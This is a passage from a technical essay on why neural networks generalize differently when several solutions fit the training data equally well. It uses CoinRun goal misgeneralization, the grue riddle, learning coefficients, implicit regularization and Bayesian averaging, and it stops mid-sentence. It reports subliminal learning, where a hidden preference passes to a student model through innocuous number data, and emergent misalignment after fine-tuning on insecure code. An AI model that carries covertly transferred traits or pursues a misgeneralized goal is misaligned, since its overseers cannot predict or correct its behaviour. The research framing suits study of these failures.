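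"Collect the coin" also has a switch when it is described in terms of the other goal. It becomes "go to the end while the coin is there, and otherwise go wherever the coin is". As with green and grue, each goal needs a switch only in the other's vocabulary. So we can't rule out a goal just because it has a switch in the designer's vocabulary, and the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained generally behaved as if they had such a goal.

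The descriptions of the two goals are symmetric, but one goal may still be harder for a network to implement. A network with a separate component that detects the end of training would probably need more machinery than one that runs right in every level, though how much more depends on the network.

### Goals that behavior cannot reveal

Goodman's riddle would disappear if one could observe every case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that would remain. They consider AI systems that try to infer what people want from what they do, and assume an observer who already knows a person's whole policy $\pi$, meaning the action the person would take in every possible situation.

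They model the person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation, and the planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, with whatever mistakes and biases the person has. The observer knows only the result, $p(R) = \pi$, and many pairs produce it. Three of them are absurd but very simple to construct:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward |
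| 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A preference for simplicity does not exclude the three pairs in the table. In any pair that fits, applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, so the pair contains all the information in $\pi$ and cannot be much simpler than $\pi$. Each pair in the table needs only a few more bits than $\pi$, so all three are close to the simplest possible explanation.

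Every realistic explanation also has an opposite. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ also gives $\pi$, at almost the same complexity. A simplicity prior therefore can't be used to tell whether a person is competently pursuing something or incompetently trying to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to state exactly how large each human bias is. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

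An agent that runs past the coin could likewise want to reach the end and be good at it, or want the coin and be bad at getting it. Both explanations predict the same behavior in every level, so the result does not limit predictions of off-distribution behavior. The result matters when someone asks what the agent would do with a better planner, or builds another system to serve the same goal. If the planner could be anything, then whatever policy that other system might follow, its shortfall under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

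Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument also depends on the choice of language. In a suitably odd language, the realistic explanation could have a one-bit program. They restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take only a short program, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also consider changing the measure of simplicity. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help, because the planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than $\pi$ does. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but one could still combine two absurd pairs, using one in some situations and the other in the rest, to divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

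A more promising reply is to look inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, and only one possible hand of Bob's can beat it. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but the program that chooses it would differ. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half.

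Reading the program settles the question only if its variables mean what their names suggest. The features inside a trained network have no names, so a researcher would have to establish what each one responds to.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that go beyond simplicity, since they often agree about what others want. An AI system would need some of these assumptions built in.

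### The network's own language

The riddle rules out deriving a preference from the data alone, but a particular learner can still have one. A network's architecture, distribution of initial weights and training procedure together act as its language, and they determine which predicates are simple to express. Mathematicians can define a universal machine on which "grue" takes one bit, but whether a given network resembles that machine is an empirical question. The bias that Mingard and colleagues measured is part of the answer for small networks.

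The learning coefficient has an advantage over Kolmogorov complexity here, since the network itself supplies the language and nobody has to choose a universal machine. But it can still miss the part of the language that matters. Imagine two identical networks that sort green stones from blue ones, each with a single sensor. Sensor A reports $c$, the color. Sensor B contains a clock and reports $g = cs$, so its readings reverse for stones first examined after $t$. Each network multiplies its reading by a weight $a$ and adds a weight $b$. All the training stones come from before $t$, half of them green, and the correct output is $c$ plus noise of variance 1. The excess loss for both networks is

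$$K = \tfrac12\left[(a-1)^2 + b^2\right].$$

The only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, with $\lambda = 1$. Given a green stone that nobody examined before $t$, the network with sensor A outputs 1 and the network with sensor B outputs −1. The first has extended "green" and the second "grue", although their training numbers were identical. Any measure computed from those numbers, including $\lambda$ and basin volume, is therefore the same for both networks.

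In this case one could open the sensors and look for a clock. In a deep network, the early layers act as a sensor for the later ones, and training sets the weights of those early layers. A feature that always matched the coin in training could respond to either the coin or the end of the level when the two are in different places. Researchers can find out which it responds to by testing the early layers on other inputs or by working out what their weights compute.

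The network's language could then resemble ours for some distinctions and not others, so each distinction that matters is a separate question. High accuracy on ordinary test data is only weak evidence that the two languages are similar, because "green" and "grue" fit all data from before $t$ equally well. More varied training can settle a particular case, and it largely did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few training levels. But the levels in any finite set, however varied, still share other features, and a goal could depend on one of those instead.

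## What fixes a network's behavior along flat directions

In the network $f(x) = a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, where $x_3$ is always 0 in training, the training data do not constrain $b$, and every value of $b$ has the same learning coefficient. The value a trained network ends up with depends on where training started and how it proceeded.

### Three ways to be flat

Moving along some flat directions, such as the rescaling of a ReLU unit, never changes the network's output. In $f(x) = v\max(0,\,w\,x_1)$, with positive weights, positive training inputs and $x_1$ as the correct output, every setting with $vw = 1$ fits the training data and gives the same output on every input. This network has two parameters, one flat direction and $\lambda = 1/2$, as does the linear network $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$. But in the linear network, moving along the flat direction changes the output whenever $x_3$ is nonzero. A rescaling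 symmetry and a response that the training data doesn't determine lower the coefficient by the same amount, so we can't tell from its value which one a network has.

Along other directions, the second derivative of the loss is zero but the loss still rises. Suppose $x_3$ varies in training, independently of $x_1$ and with mean square 1, and the network is $a\,x_1 + b^2x_3$. The excess loss then contains the term $\tfrac12 b^4$, whose second derivative is zero at $b = 0$. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) use the local learning coefficient (LLC) at such points, where second derivatives don't determine the volume. Here $b$ contributes 1/4 to the LLC, compared with 0 for an exactly flat direction and 1/2 for an ordinary one.

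The training data do determine $b$ in this case, but gradient descent approaches that value slowly. With training time measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, reducing $b$ from 0.8 to 0.008 takes about 3,900 units, compared with 4.6 if $b$ entered the function linearly. If a run stops early, $b$ can therefore keep much of its starting value.

### Gradient descent keeps what it was given

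For an exactly flat direction, linear regression gives a complete answer. Let each row of a matrix $X$ be a training input, and let $y$ hold the $n$ correct outputs. The loss and its gradient are

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2n}\,\|Xw - y\|^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \tfrac1n X^{\top}(Xw - y).$$

The gradient is a sum of training inputs, each weighted by the error on it. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds some combination of training inputs to $w$, and the part of $w$ perpendicular to all of them never changes.

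Suppose training starts at $w_0$ and ends at a best fit $w_\infty$. Any other best fit $w'$ gives the same outputs on the training inputs, so $w' - w_\infty$ is perpendicular to all of them. It is then also perpendicular to $w_\infty - w_0$, which is a combination of them, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|w' - w_0\|^2 = \|w' - w_\infty\|^2 + \|w_\infty - w_0\|^2.$$

Gradient descent finds the best fit closest to its starting point. If $b$ starts at 0.8 in the network $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, it stays at 0.8 while $a$ moves to 1, so the output for $x_1 = x_3 = 1$ is 1.8.

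The same rule determines what the linear CoinRun network does. The network runs $a$ times the distance to the coin plus $c$ times the distance to the end, and every solution with $a + c = 1$ fits the training data. If training starts at zero, the closest solution is $a = c = 1/2$. With the coin at distance 2 and the end at distance 10, the network then runs a distance of 6, past the coin but short of the end.

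That compromise depends on the two features having the same scale. Suppose the network receives the distance to the end multiplied by 3. The weights that fit the training data now satisfy $a + 3c = 1$. The solution closest to zero is $a = 0.1$, $c = 0.3$, so the network outputs a distance of 9.2, most of the way to the end. Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each weight's steps by the typical size of its gradient, would move $a$ and $c$ equally and end at $a = c = 0.25$, which gives 8. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at all of these solutions.

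### Weight decay and gradient noise

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.01, each step multiplies $b$ by 0.99999. After 100,000 steps $b$ has fallen from 0.8 to 0.29, and after a million it is practically zero. Weight decay thus makes $b$ depend less on its starting value and more on the length of training, until the run is so long that neither matters.

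Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, so its steps are noisy. The noise leaves $b$ at 0.8, because the gradient for $b$ on each example is the error times $x_3$, which is zero.

Noise can have a subtler effect in networks with more than one layer. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied SGD with label noise, which adds a fresh random error to the correct output at every step. They proved that an exact fit attracts this process only if, among nearby exact fits, it minimizes

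$$R(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\nabla_w f(x_i, w)\|^2.$$

At an exact fit, $R$ is proportional to the total curvature of the training loss. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) extended this local result in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a curvature penalty. The penalty is stronger with a higher learning rate or more noise, and weaker with a larger batch size. They also note that SGD without label noise stays stuck at any exact fit, because the gradient there is zero on every example.

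Noise that averages to zero can still push the weights in a definite direction. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) explain that the weights jitter quickly in the steep directions, and the jitter does not quite cancel out because the steepness varies from place to place. The resulting slow drift along the set of weights that fit the training data exactly takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps at learning rate $\eta$.

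In $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, the gradient of the output on a training input is $(x_1, 0)$ whatever the weights are, so $R$ is constant and $b$ stays at 0.8 even with label noise. Now add a weight in front:

$$f(x) = c\,(a\,x_1 + b\,x_3).$$

Let $g$ be the error on one example, including the label noise. A step changes $a$ by $-\eta g c\,x_1$ and $c$ by $-\eta g a\,x_1$, and multiplying out gives

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - c_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 g^2x_1^2)\,(a^2 - c^2).$$

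So $a$ and $c$ slowly become equal, while the ordinary gradient keeps their product near 1. With $\eta = 0.01$ and noise and inputs of variance 1, the gap between them shrinks by about one part in 10,000 per step. If training starts at $a = 2$, $c = 1/2$ and $b = 0.8$, the response to $x_3 = 1$, which is $cb$, rises from 0.4 to about 0.8. If it starts at $a = 1/2$ and $c = 2$ with the same $b$, the response falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. The noise changes the response to an input that never occurs in training, although $b$ never moves and the drift depends only on training curvature.

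Blanc and colleagues observed a similar effect in two-layer ReLU networks trained on 12 points. Five random starts without label noise gave five visibly different curves through the points, while ten starts with label noise gave simple curves, close to straight lines between neighboring points. Their theorem covers only the range between the first and last points, so it does not determine how the curves continue beyond the data.

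Noise can also favor the solution with the higher LLC. In the earlier network with two outputs, $f(x) = (a_1, a_2)(b\,x_1 + x_3)$, where both correct outputs are 0, the active solutions have $b = 0$ and an LLC of 1/2, while the silent ones have an LLC of 1. If each output receives its own label noise, $R$ at an active solution is proportional to $a_1^2 + a_2^2$, so the weights drift towards the silent solutions. The theory of Li and colleagues doesn't determine what happens when all three weights are near zero, because the two sets of solutions cross there. Curvature and the LLC, both properties of the training loss, can therefore rank the same two solutions differently.

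It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary training. Most developers don't add label noise, but Blanc and colleagues suggest that data a network can't fit exactly might have a similar effect. Text would be an example of such data, since the same opening can continue in many ways.

### What pretraining supplies

A starting value of 0.8 could come from random initialization. When developers fine-tune a pretrained model on a narrower dataset, the starting value comes from pretraining. If $x_3$ appeared in the pretraining data with a correct response of 0.8, fine-tuning on data without $x_3$ leaves that response unchanged. The table gives the output of $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$ at $x_1 = x_3 = 1$, with training inputs of mean square 1.

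| Procedure | Final $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without minibatch or label noise | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Weight decay as above, 100,000 steps | 0.29 | 1.28 |
| Weight decay as above, indefinitely | 0 | 0.99 |
| Gradient descent after pretraining that left $b = -1$ | −1 | 0 |

With weight decay the output ends just below 1 because the decay also pulls $a$ down slightly.

In a network with more than one layer, fine-tuning can worsen the response to inputs along a direction without changing the first-layer weights for that direction. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a linear network with a pretrained first layer and a new output layer. Fine-tuning doesn't change the first layer in directions perpendicular to the fine-tuning inputs, but it does change the output layer, which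 also affects the response in those directions.

In a version with three weights, $f(x) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_3x_3)$, pretraining leaves $b_1 = b_3 = 1$. The correct output is $x_1 + x_3$, but $x_3 = 0$ throughout fine-tuning. Training only $v$ gives $v = 1$, which gives the correct output for every input. Training all the weights from $v = 0$ with small steps keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ at −1, so the weights fit the data, $vb_1 = 1$, when $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The coefficient on $x_3$, $vb_3$, is then about 0.79 instead of 1, although $b_3$ has not changed.

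Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten image datasets paired with shifted test data. Fine-tuning the whole network gave higher average accuracy on the original distribution than training only the output layer (85% versus 83%), but lower average accuracy on the shifted data (59% versus 66%). Training the output layer first and then the whole network did better than either method on both kinds of data. Fine-tuning the whole network was no longer worse on the shifted data when the shift was small or the pretrained features were poor.

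### Equal accuracy, different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter when two rules fit the training data equally well. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. They then tested the networks on strings with equal numbers of each in the wrong order, such as "))((".

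All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training, but they differed widely on the new strings. Changing only the random initial weights, or only the order of the data, could shift the share of these new strings that a network classified by nesting by more than 90 percentage points. The two mattered about equally. Weight decay made the results more consistent, but it favored counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two.

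Without weight decay, 18 of the 30 single-layer networks classified the new strings by their first symbol alone. That rule often fails on the training strings, so no network could have used it there. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training, that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings, and that without weight decay nothing removes it. Every single-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting.

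The LLCs of the finished networks may well differ, since the networks compute their answers in different ways. Li and colleagues did find a sign of the rule using only training strings, in the networks' attention patterns, which control how much weight each symbol gets. Among the networks with two or three layers, 96% of those whose attention tracked nesting rejected most of the new strings, although a third of the networks that rejected most of them lacked the pattern. So measurements on training inputs can be informative about tied rules. The researchers measured internal activity, however, and needed other networks and test strings to establish what the pattern indicated.

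Weight decay is not always decisive. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a network trained without it learned modular addition and generalized. However, the test sums came from the same table as the training sums, as in the grokking study.

### Subliminal learning

A direction can look flat on a dataset when it isn't. The clearest evidence is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often answers "cat".

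Some short algebra shows why this can happen when the two models start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, and let the student learn to match its outputs on the number prompts $x$. To first order the outputs differ by $\varepsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared difference then moves the student by

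$$\delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta)\,\nabla f(x)\bigr], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta)^2\bigr] \ge 0.$$

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that when $\delta\cdot\Delta$ is positive, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. Such a step therefore tends to strengthen the teacher's preference in the student. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for models that share initial weights.

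The quantity is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on any of the number prompts. In $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, a teacher that differs from the student only in $b$ gives the same outputs whenever $x_3 = 0$, so nothing would transfer. The weights behind a preference for cats must therefore affect the numbers slightly, even though a reader sees no connection.

If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its gradients are different and the argument no longer guarantees the sign. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models. Tang and colleagues did find some in small language models, where they compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students beat every control, and their median gain in the probability of the chosen animal was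 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of pretraining data were different, 19% of students beat every control, and their median gain was 0.8 points. Shared initial weights are evidently not necessary for transfer, but they make a large difference.

The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues called the effect an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank correction to each weight matrix, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With about 26,000 number sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with rank-1 LoRA. But full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when the researchers used far more data, and Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full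 fine-tuning in a small model.

Feng and colleagues also found that penalizing large corrections, which keeps the weights closer to where they started, made the transfer stronger. They suggest that simpler ways of matching the numbers express the preference more strongly. In $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, a penalty on distance from the starting weights would hold $b$ at 0.8. If a direction is only approximately flat, a network can stay close to its original weights and still behave differently.

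The number data affect the loss along the direction that carries the preference, so a measure based on that loss could in principle detect the preference. It could not do so along an exactly flat direction, where the data do not affect the loss. In $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, we can calculate $b$ from its starting value, the strength of the weight decay and the number of steps, and knowing $\lambda$ does not help.

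## Averaging over solutions versus training one network

A training run on $f(x) = a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$ ends with a single value of $b$, but a Bayesian learner keeps every value that the data allow. To predict the output $y$ for an input $x$, it averages the predictions of all parameter settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw,$$

where $D$ is the training data. The theory behind the learning coefficient describes this posterior. Using the coefficient to predict what one trained network will do therefore assumes that the network resembles the average, or at least a typical setting in it.

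### Where the weights come from

If two parameter settings $w$ and $w'$ give the same output on every training input, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their prior densities unchanged:

$$\frac{p(w|D)}{p(w'|D)} = \frac{\varphi(w)}{\varphi(w')}.$$

In the linear CoinRun network, where $a$ multiplies the distance to the coin and $c$ the distance to the end, the data fix $a + c = 1$ but not $v = a - c$. If $a$ and $c$ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, $v$ keeps its prior variance of 2 no matter how many levels the learner sees. With the coin at distance 2 and the end at distance 10, the output is $6 - 4v$. The average output is 6, but individual solutions vary around it with a standard deviation of 5.7.

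This seems to conflict with the earlier result that the odds between two regions change as $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. But a region also contains settings that fit the data only approximately, and more data rules out more of them. The mass of a region is about $c\,n^{-\lambda}$ when $m = 1$, so

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx \frac{c_A}{c_B}\;n^{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}.$$

If the coefficients are equal, $n$ drops out and the odds stay at $c_A/c_B$, which depends on the prior and on how fast the training loss rises around each solution.

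Suppose the posterior gives a weight of 0.7 to the end-seeking solution and 0.3 to the coin-seeking one. In a new level, the coin is on a ledge above the player. The coin-seeking network jumps with probability 0.98 and the end-seeking one with probability 0.02, so the Bayesian average probability of jumping is 0.308. A single network drawn from the posterior jumps with probability 0.98 or 0.02. If jumping is correct, the average has a loss of 1.18 nats, while a single network has an expected loss of 2.74 nats.

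The hedge is less useful for choosing an action. An agent that always takes the action with the higher average probability never jumps, whereas 30% of the single networks would usually get the coin. Averaging distances can be even worse. If one solution runs a distance of 10 and the other runs 2, the weighted average is 7.6, where there is neither a coin nor the end of the level.

If the coin-seeking solution instead had a coefficient lower by 0.5, a thousandfold increase in data would multiply its odds by about 32 and raise its weight from 0.3 to 0.93. If the coefficients differed by several units, the average would soon nearly match a single solution as the data grew.

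### Equal loss with different errors

Two solutions can have the same average loss but make different mistakes in training. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, derive how the posterior behaves in this case. In their example, the correct output rises, stays level and then falls as the input goes from −2 to 2. The model is a single S-shaped curve, which can follow the rise or the fall but not both. Its two best settings are mirror images with equal average loss.

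On any finite sample, one of the two fits better by luck. Let $V$ be the variance, over single samples, of the difference between the log probabilities that the two solutions assign. The difference over $n$ samples then has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{nV}$. This adds a term to the expected free energy:

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] = nL(w_0) - \mu\sqrt n + \hat\lambda\log n - (\hat m - 1)\log\log n + O(1), \qquad \mu = \sqrt{\frac{V}{2\pi}}.$$

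Here $\hat\lambda$ is the average of the two coefficients, weighted by how often each solution fits the sample better, and $\hat m$ is the same weighted average of the multiplicities. In simulations with 100 to 600 samples, the free energy differed from this formula by a roughly constant amount.

The random term is large, with a standard deviation of 100 nats if $V = 0.01$ and there are a million data points. With equal coefficients and constants, one solution gets more than 99% of the posterior in about 96% of datasets, and chance determines which. Lowering a solution's coefficient by 1 raises its log odds by only 13.8 nats, which often isn't enough to determine which solution dominates. Equal average losses are therefore not enough to give odds of $n^{\Delta\lambda}$.

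For two goals that agree on every training input, $V = 0$ and $\mu = 0$, so a lucky sample cannot favor either goal.

### Averaging over weights the data never tested

Averaging over every solution that fits the training data can make predictions worse on new inputs. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain why using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always zero. A weight that multiplies such a pixel never affects a training output. They prove that if the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. Networks drawn from the posterior therefore have random weights on the corner pixels. Noise in the corners of a test image passes through these weights and disturbs the rest of the network.

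The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation,

$$\sum_j k_j x_j = k_0,$$

with the constants scaled so that all their squares sum to 1. (In CoinRun, the equation would state that the distance to the coin equals the distance to the end.) Suppose the weights $w_j$ and the bias $h$ of a unit in the first layer have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance $\alpha^2$. Then the combination $\sum_j k_jw_j - k_0h$ still has a normal posterior with mean 0 and variance $\alpha^2$. By contrast, the single setting with the highest posterior density, called the MAP solution, has this combination at zero. Izmailov and colleagues prove a similar result for convolutional networks, where the equation has to hold for small patches of the images.

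In a model that is linear in its parameters, the random weights cancel in the average, so the average prediction and the MAP prediction are the same. A ReLU prevents this. An example is $f(x) = \max(0,\,x_1 + b\,x_3)$, where $x_3$ is always 0 in training and $b$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 10$, the MAP solution has $b = 0$ and outputs 1, but the average output is about 4.5 because the ReLU cuts off the negative values that would have balanced the positive ones.

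To test this on real networks, the researchers sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that approximates the posterior closely. They compared the average over these samples with a single network trained with weight decay, which approximates the MAP solution. In earlier work on CIFAR-10 photos, the average had been more accurate by over 5 percentage points on ordinary test images, but on the most heavily pixelated images it got 44% right while the single network got 69%. The table gives accuracies for a fully connected network on MNIST.

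| Test images | Bayesian average | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.2% | 70.6% |
| Changed brightness | 22.3% | 50.6% |
| Motion blur | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Added stripe | 34.8% | 34.1% |

A more direct test supports the explanation. The researchers added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This barely affected the single network but reduced the average's accuracy. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

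They then designed a prior that keeps first-layer weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. For a convolutional network on MNIST, this raised the accuracy of the average under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. Using this prior means assuming that a network should ignore whatever never varied in training. That is sensible for noise in the corners of an image, but it would be a bad assumption for a signal that matters when it first appears after training, such as a fire alarm.

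Averaging helped in an appendix experiment that is closer to CoinRun. The researchers changed the training images so that ten pixels identified the digit perfectly, then removed this cue in testing. A network could learn to read the digit's shape or just the ten pixels. With a convolutional network, the posterior average scored 64.3% on the test and the single network 48.6%. A deep ensemble, which is the average of ten separately trained networks, scored 73.0%. The posterior average presumably gained from including solutions that relied more on shape, though Izmailov and colleagues leave a full analysis to later work.

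### Gradient descent against the posterior

Researchers sometimes treat a trained network as a random draw from the posterior. In the linear CoinRun network, this can be exactly right along the flat direction. Gradient descent doesn't change $a - c$ from its starting value, and the posterior distribution of $a - c$ is the same as its prior. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior and there is no weight decay, many training runs will reproduce the posterior's spread of off-distribution behavior.

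The silent-switch network, $f(x) = a\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + x_3)$, gives a different result. Its silent solutions ($a = 0$) have a lower LLC than its active ones ($b_1 = b_2 = 0$). With a million samples, the posterior odds against $|a| > 1/2$ were about 1,400 to one.

Now suppose we train the network by taking small gradient steps on the average loss. Each step lowers $a^2$ and $b_1^2 + b_2^2$ by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Training ends when the smaller of the two reaches zero. If $a^2$ was larger at the start, the network ends up active.

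This happens with probability $\pi/12$, or about 26%, when the starting weights are drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$. The probability of ending with $|a| > 1/2$ is $\pi/24$, or about 13%, roughly 180 times the posterior probability. More training data would not change these figures, although weight decay or label noise could later shrink $a$.

The learning coefficient correctly ranks the two kinds of solution for a Bayesian learner, but it gives a very poor estimate of how often gradient descent finds each one. This example has only three weights, and the approximate agreement that Mingard and colleagues reported between training and the posterior suggests that such gaps may often be smaller. Still, the example shows that drawing the starting weights from the right prior is not enough to eliminate the gap.

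### How much training runs differ

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The training runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small output layer. On held-out examples like those in training, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

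They then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both contain the same words. On pairs of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. A network that always relies on shared words scores 0%, but many networks fell in between, so a single network does not always commit fully to one rule as it does in the two-goal example.

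McCoy and colleagues attributed the variation to many local minima that were equally attractive to the learner. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that networks that did well on such pairs lay in different loss basins from those that failed. Separate basins can have different LLCs, and McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 networks, so one could test whether LLCs measured on the training task predict the HANS scores.

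D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in several fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings. Some of that increase reflects lower accuracy, because classifiers that mislabel an image can choose different wrong labels.

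These are old results on models small by current standards. Comparisons across seeds remain rare for large fine-tuned models because of the cost, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes, but there are a few recent ones. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six training runs of a speech recognizer built on a language model, all started from the same weights. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on speech like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. For three runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

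Results are mixed for emergent misalignment, the tendency of some language models to give harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with controls, mostly using two seeds per model. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned with both seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was 0.99 points with one seed ($p = 0.051$) and 2.06 with the other ($p < 0.001$). This difference is weak evidence of real variation between seeds, because the first result just missed the usual threshold for significance and the second passed it.

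*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule rather than the seed and found no meaningfully different solutions. In most cases, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, including in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice. Training seems to have led to a fairly predictable solution in these experiments.

Pretraining runs also look more consistent than the BERT results might suggest. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and reports similar training dynamics across seeds, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions became more alike across seeds again late in training, while those of smaller models did not. Agreement was less reliable for rare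 words than for common ones, as one would expect if runs differ most where the training loss constrains them least.

Runs that look equally good may be far from tied in the Bayesian sense. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens had losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008 between runs. A difference of 0.008 nats per token adds up to 1.6 million nats over the training data, counting each token as a separate sample. The run with the higher loss would need a coefficient about 84,000 lower to have the higher posterior weight. Comparing real runs therefore shows how much off-distribution behavior can vary among models with similar scores, but not how the posterior weights solutions that are exactly tied.

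### Disagreement as a warning

If solutions that fit the training data disagree about a new input, the data do not determine the correct output for it. Measuring this disagreement works perfectly in the linear CoinRun network. With the coin at distance $d_1$ and the end at distance $d_2$, the standard deviation of the posterior outputs is $|d_1 - d_2|/\sqrt2$. It is zero in every training level and grows as the coin moves away from the end. Calculating it requires the new level, but not the correct action or prior knowledge that the coin matters.

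In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using disagreement between theories as a safeguard. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories about the world, one of which is true. An ordinary vote could overrule the member who is right about a danger. The safest rule would be to use the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, but this gives implausible theories as much influence as plausible ones.

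They therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. For an action in context $x$, they choose

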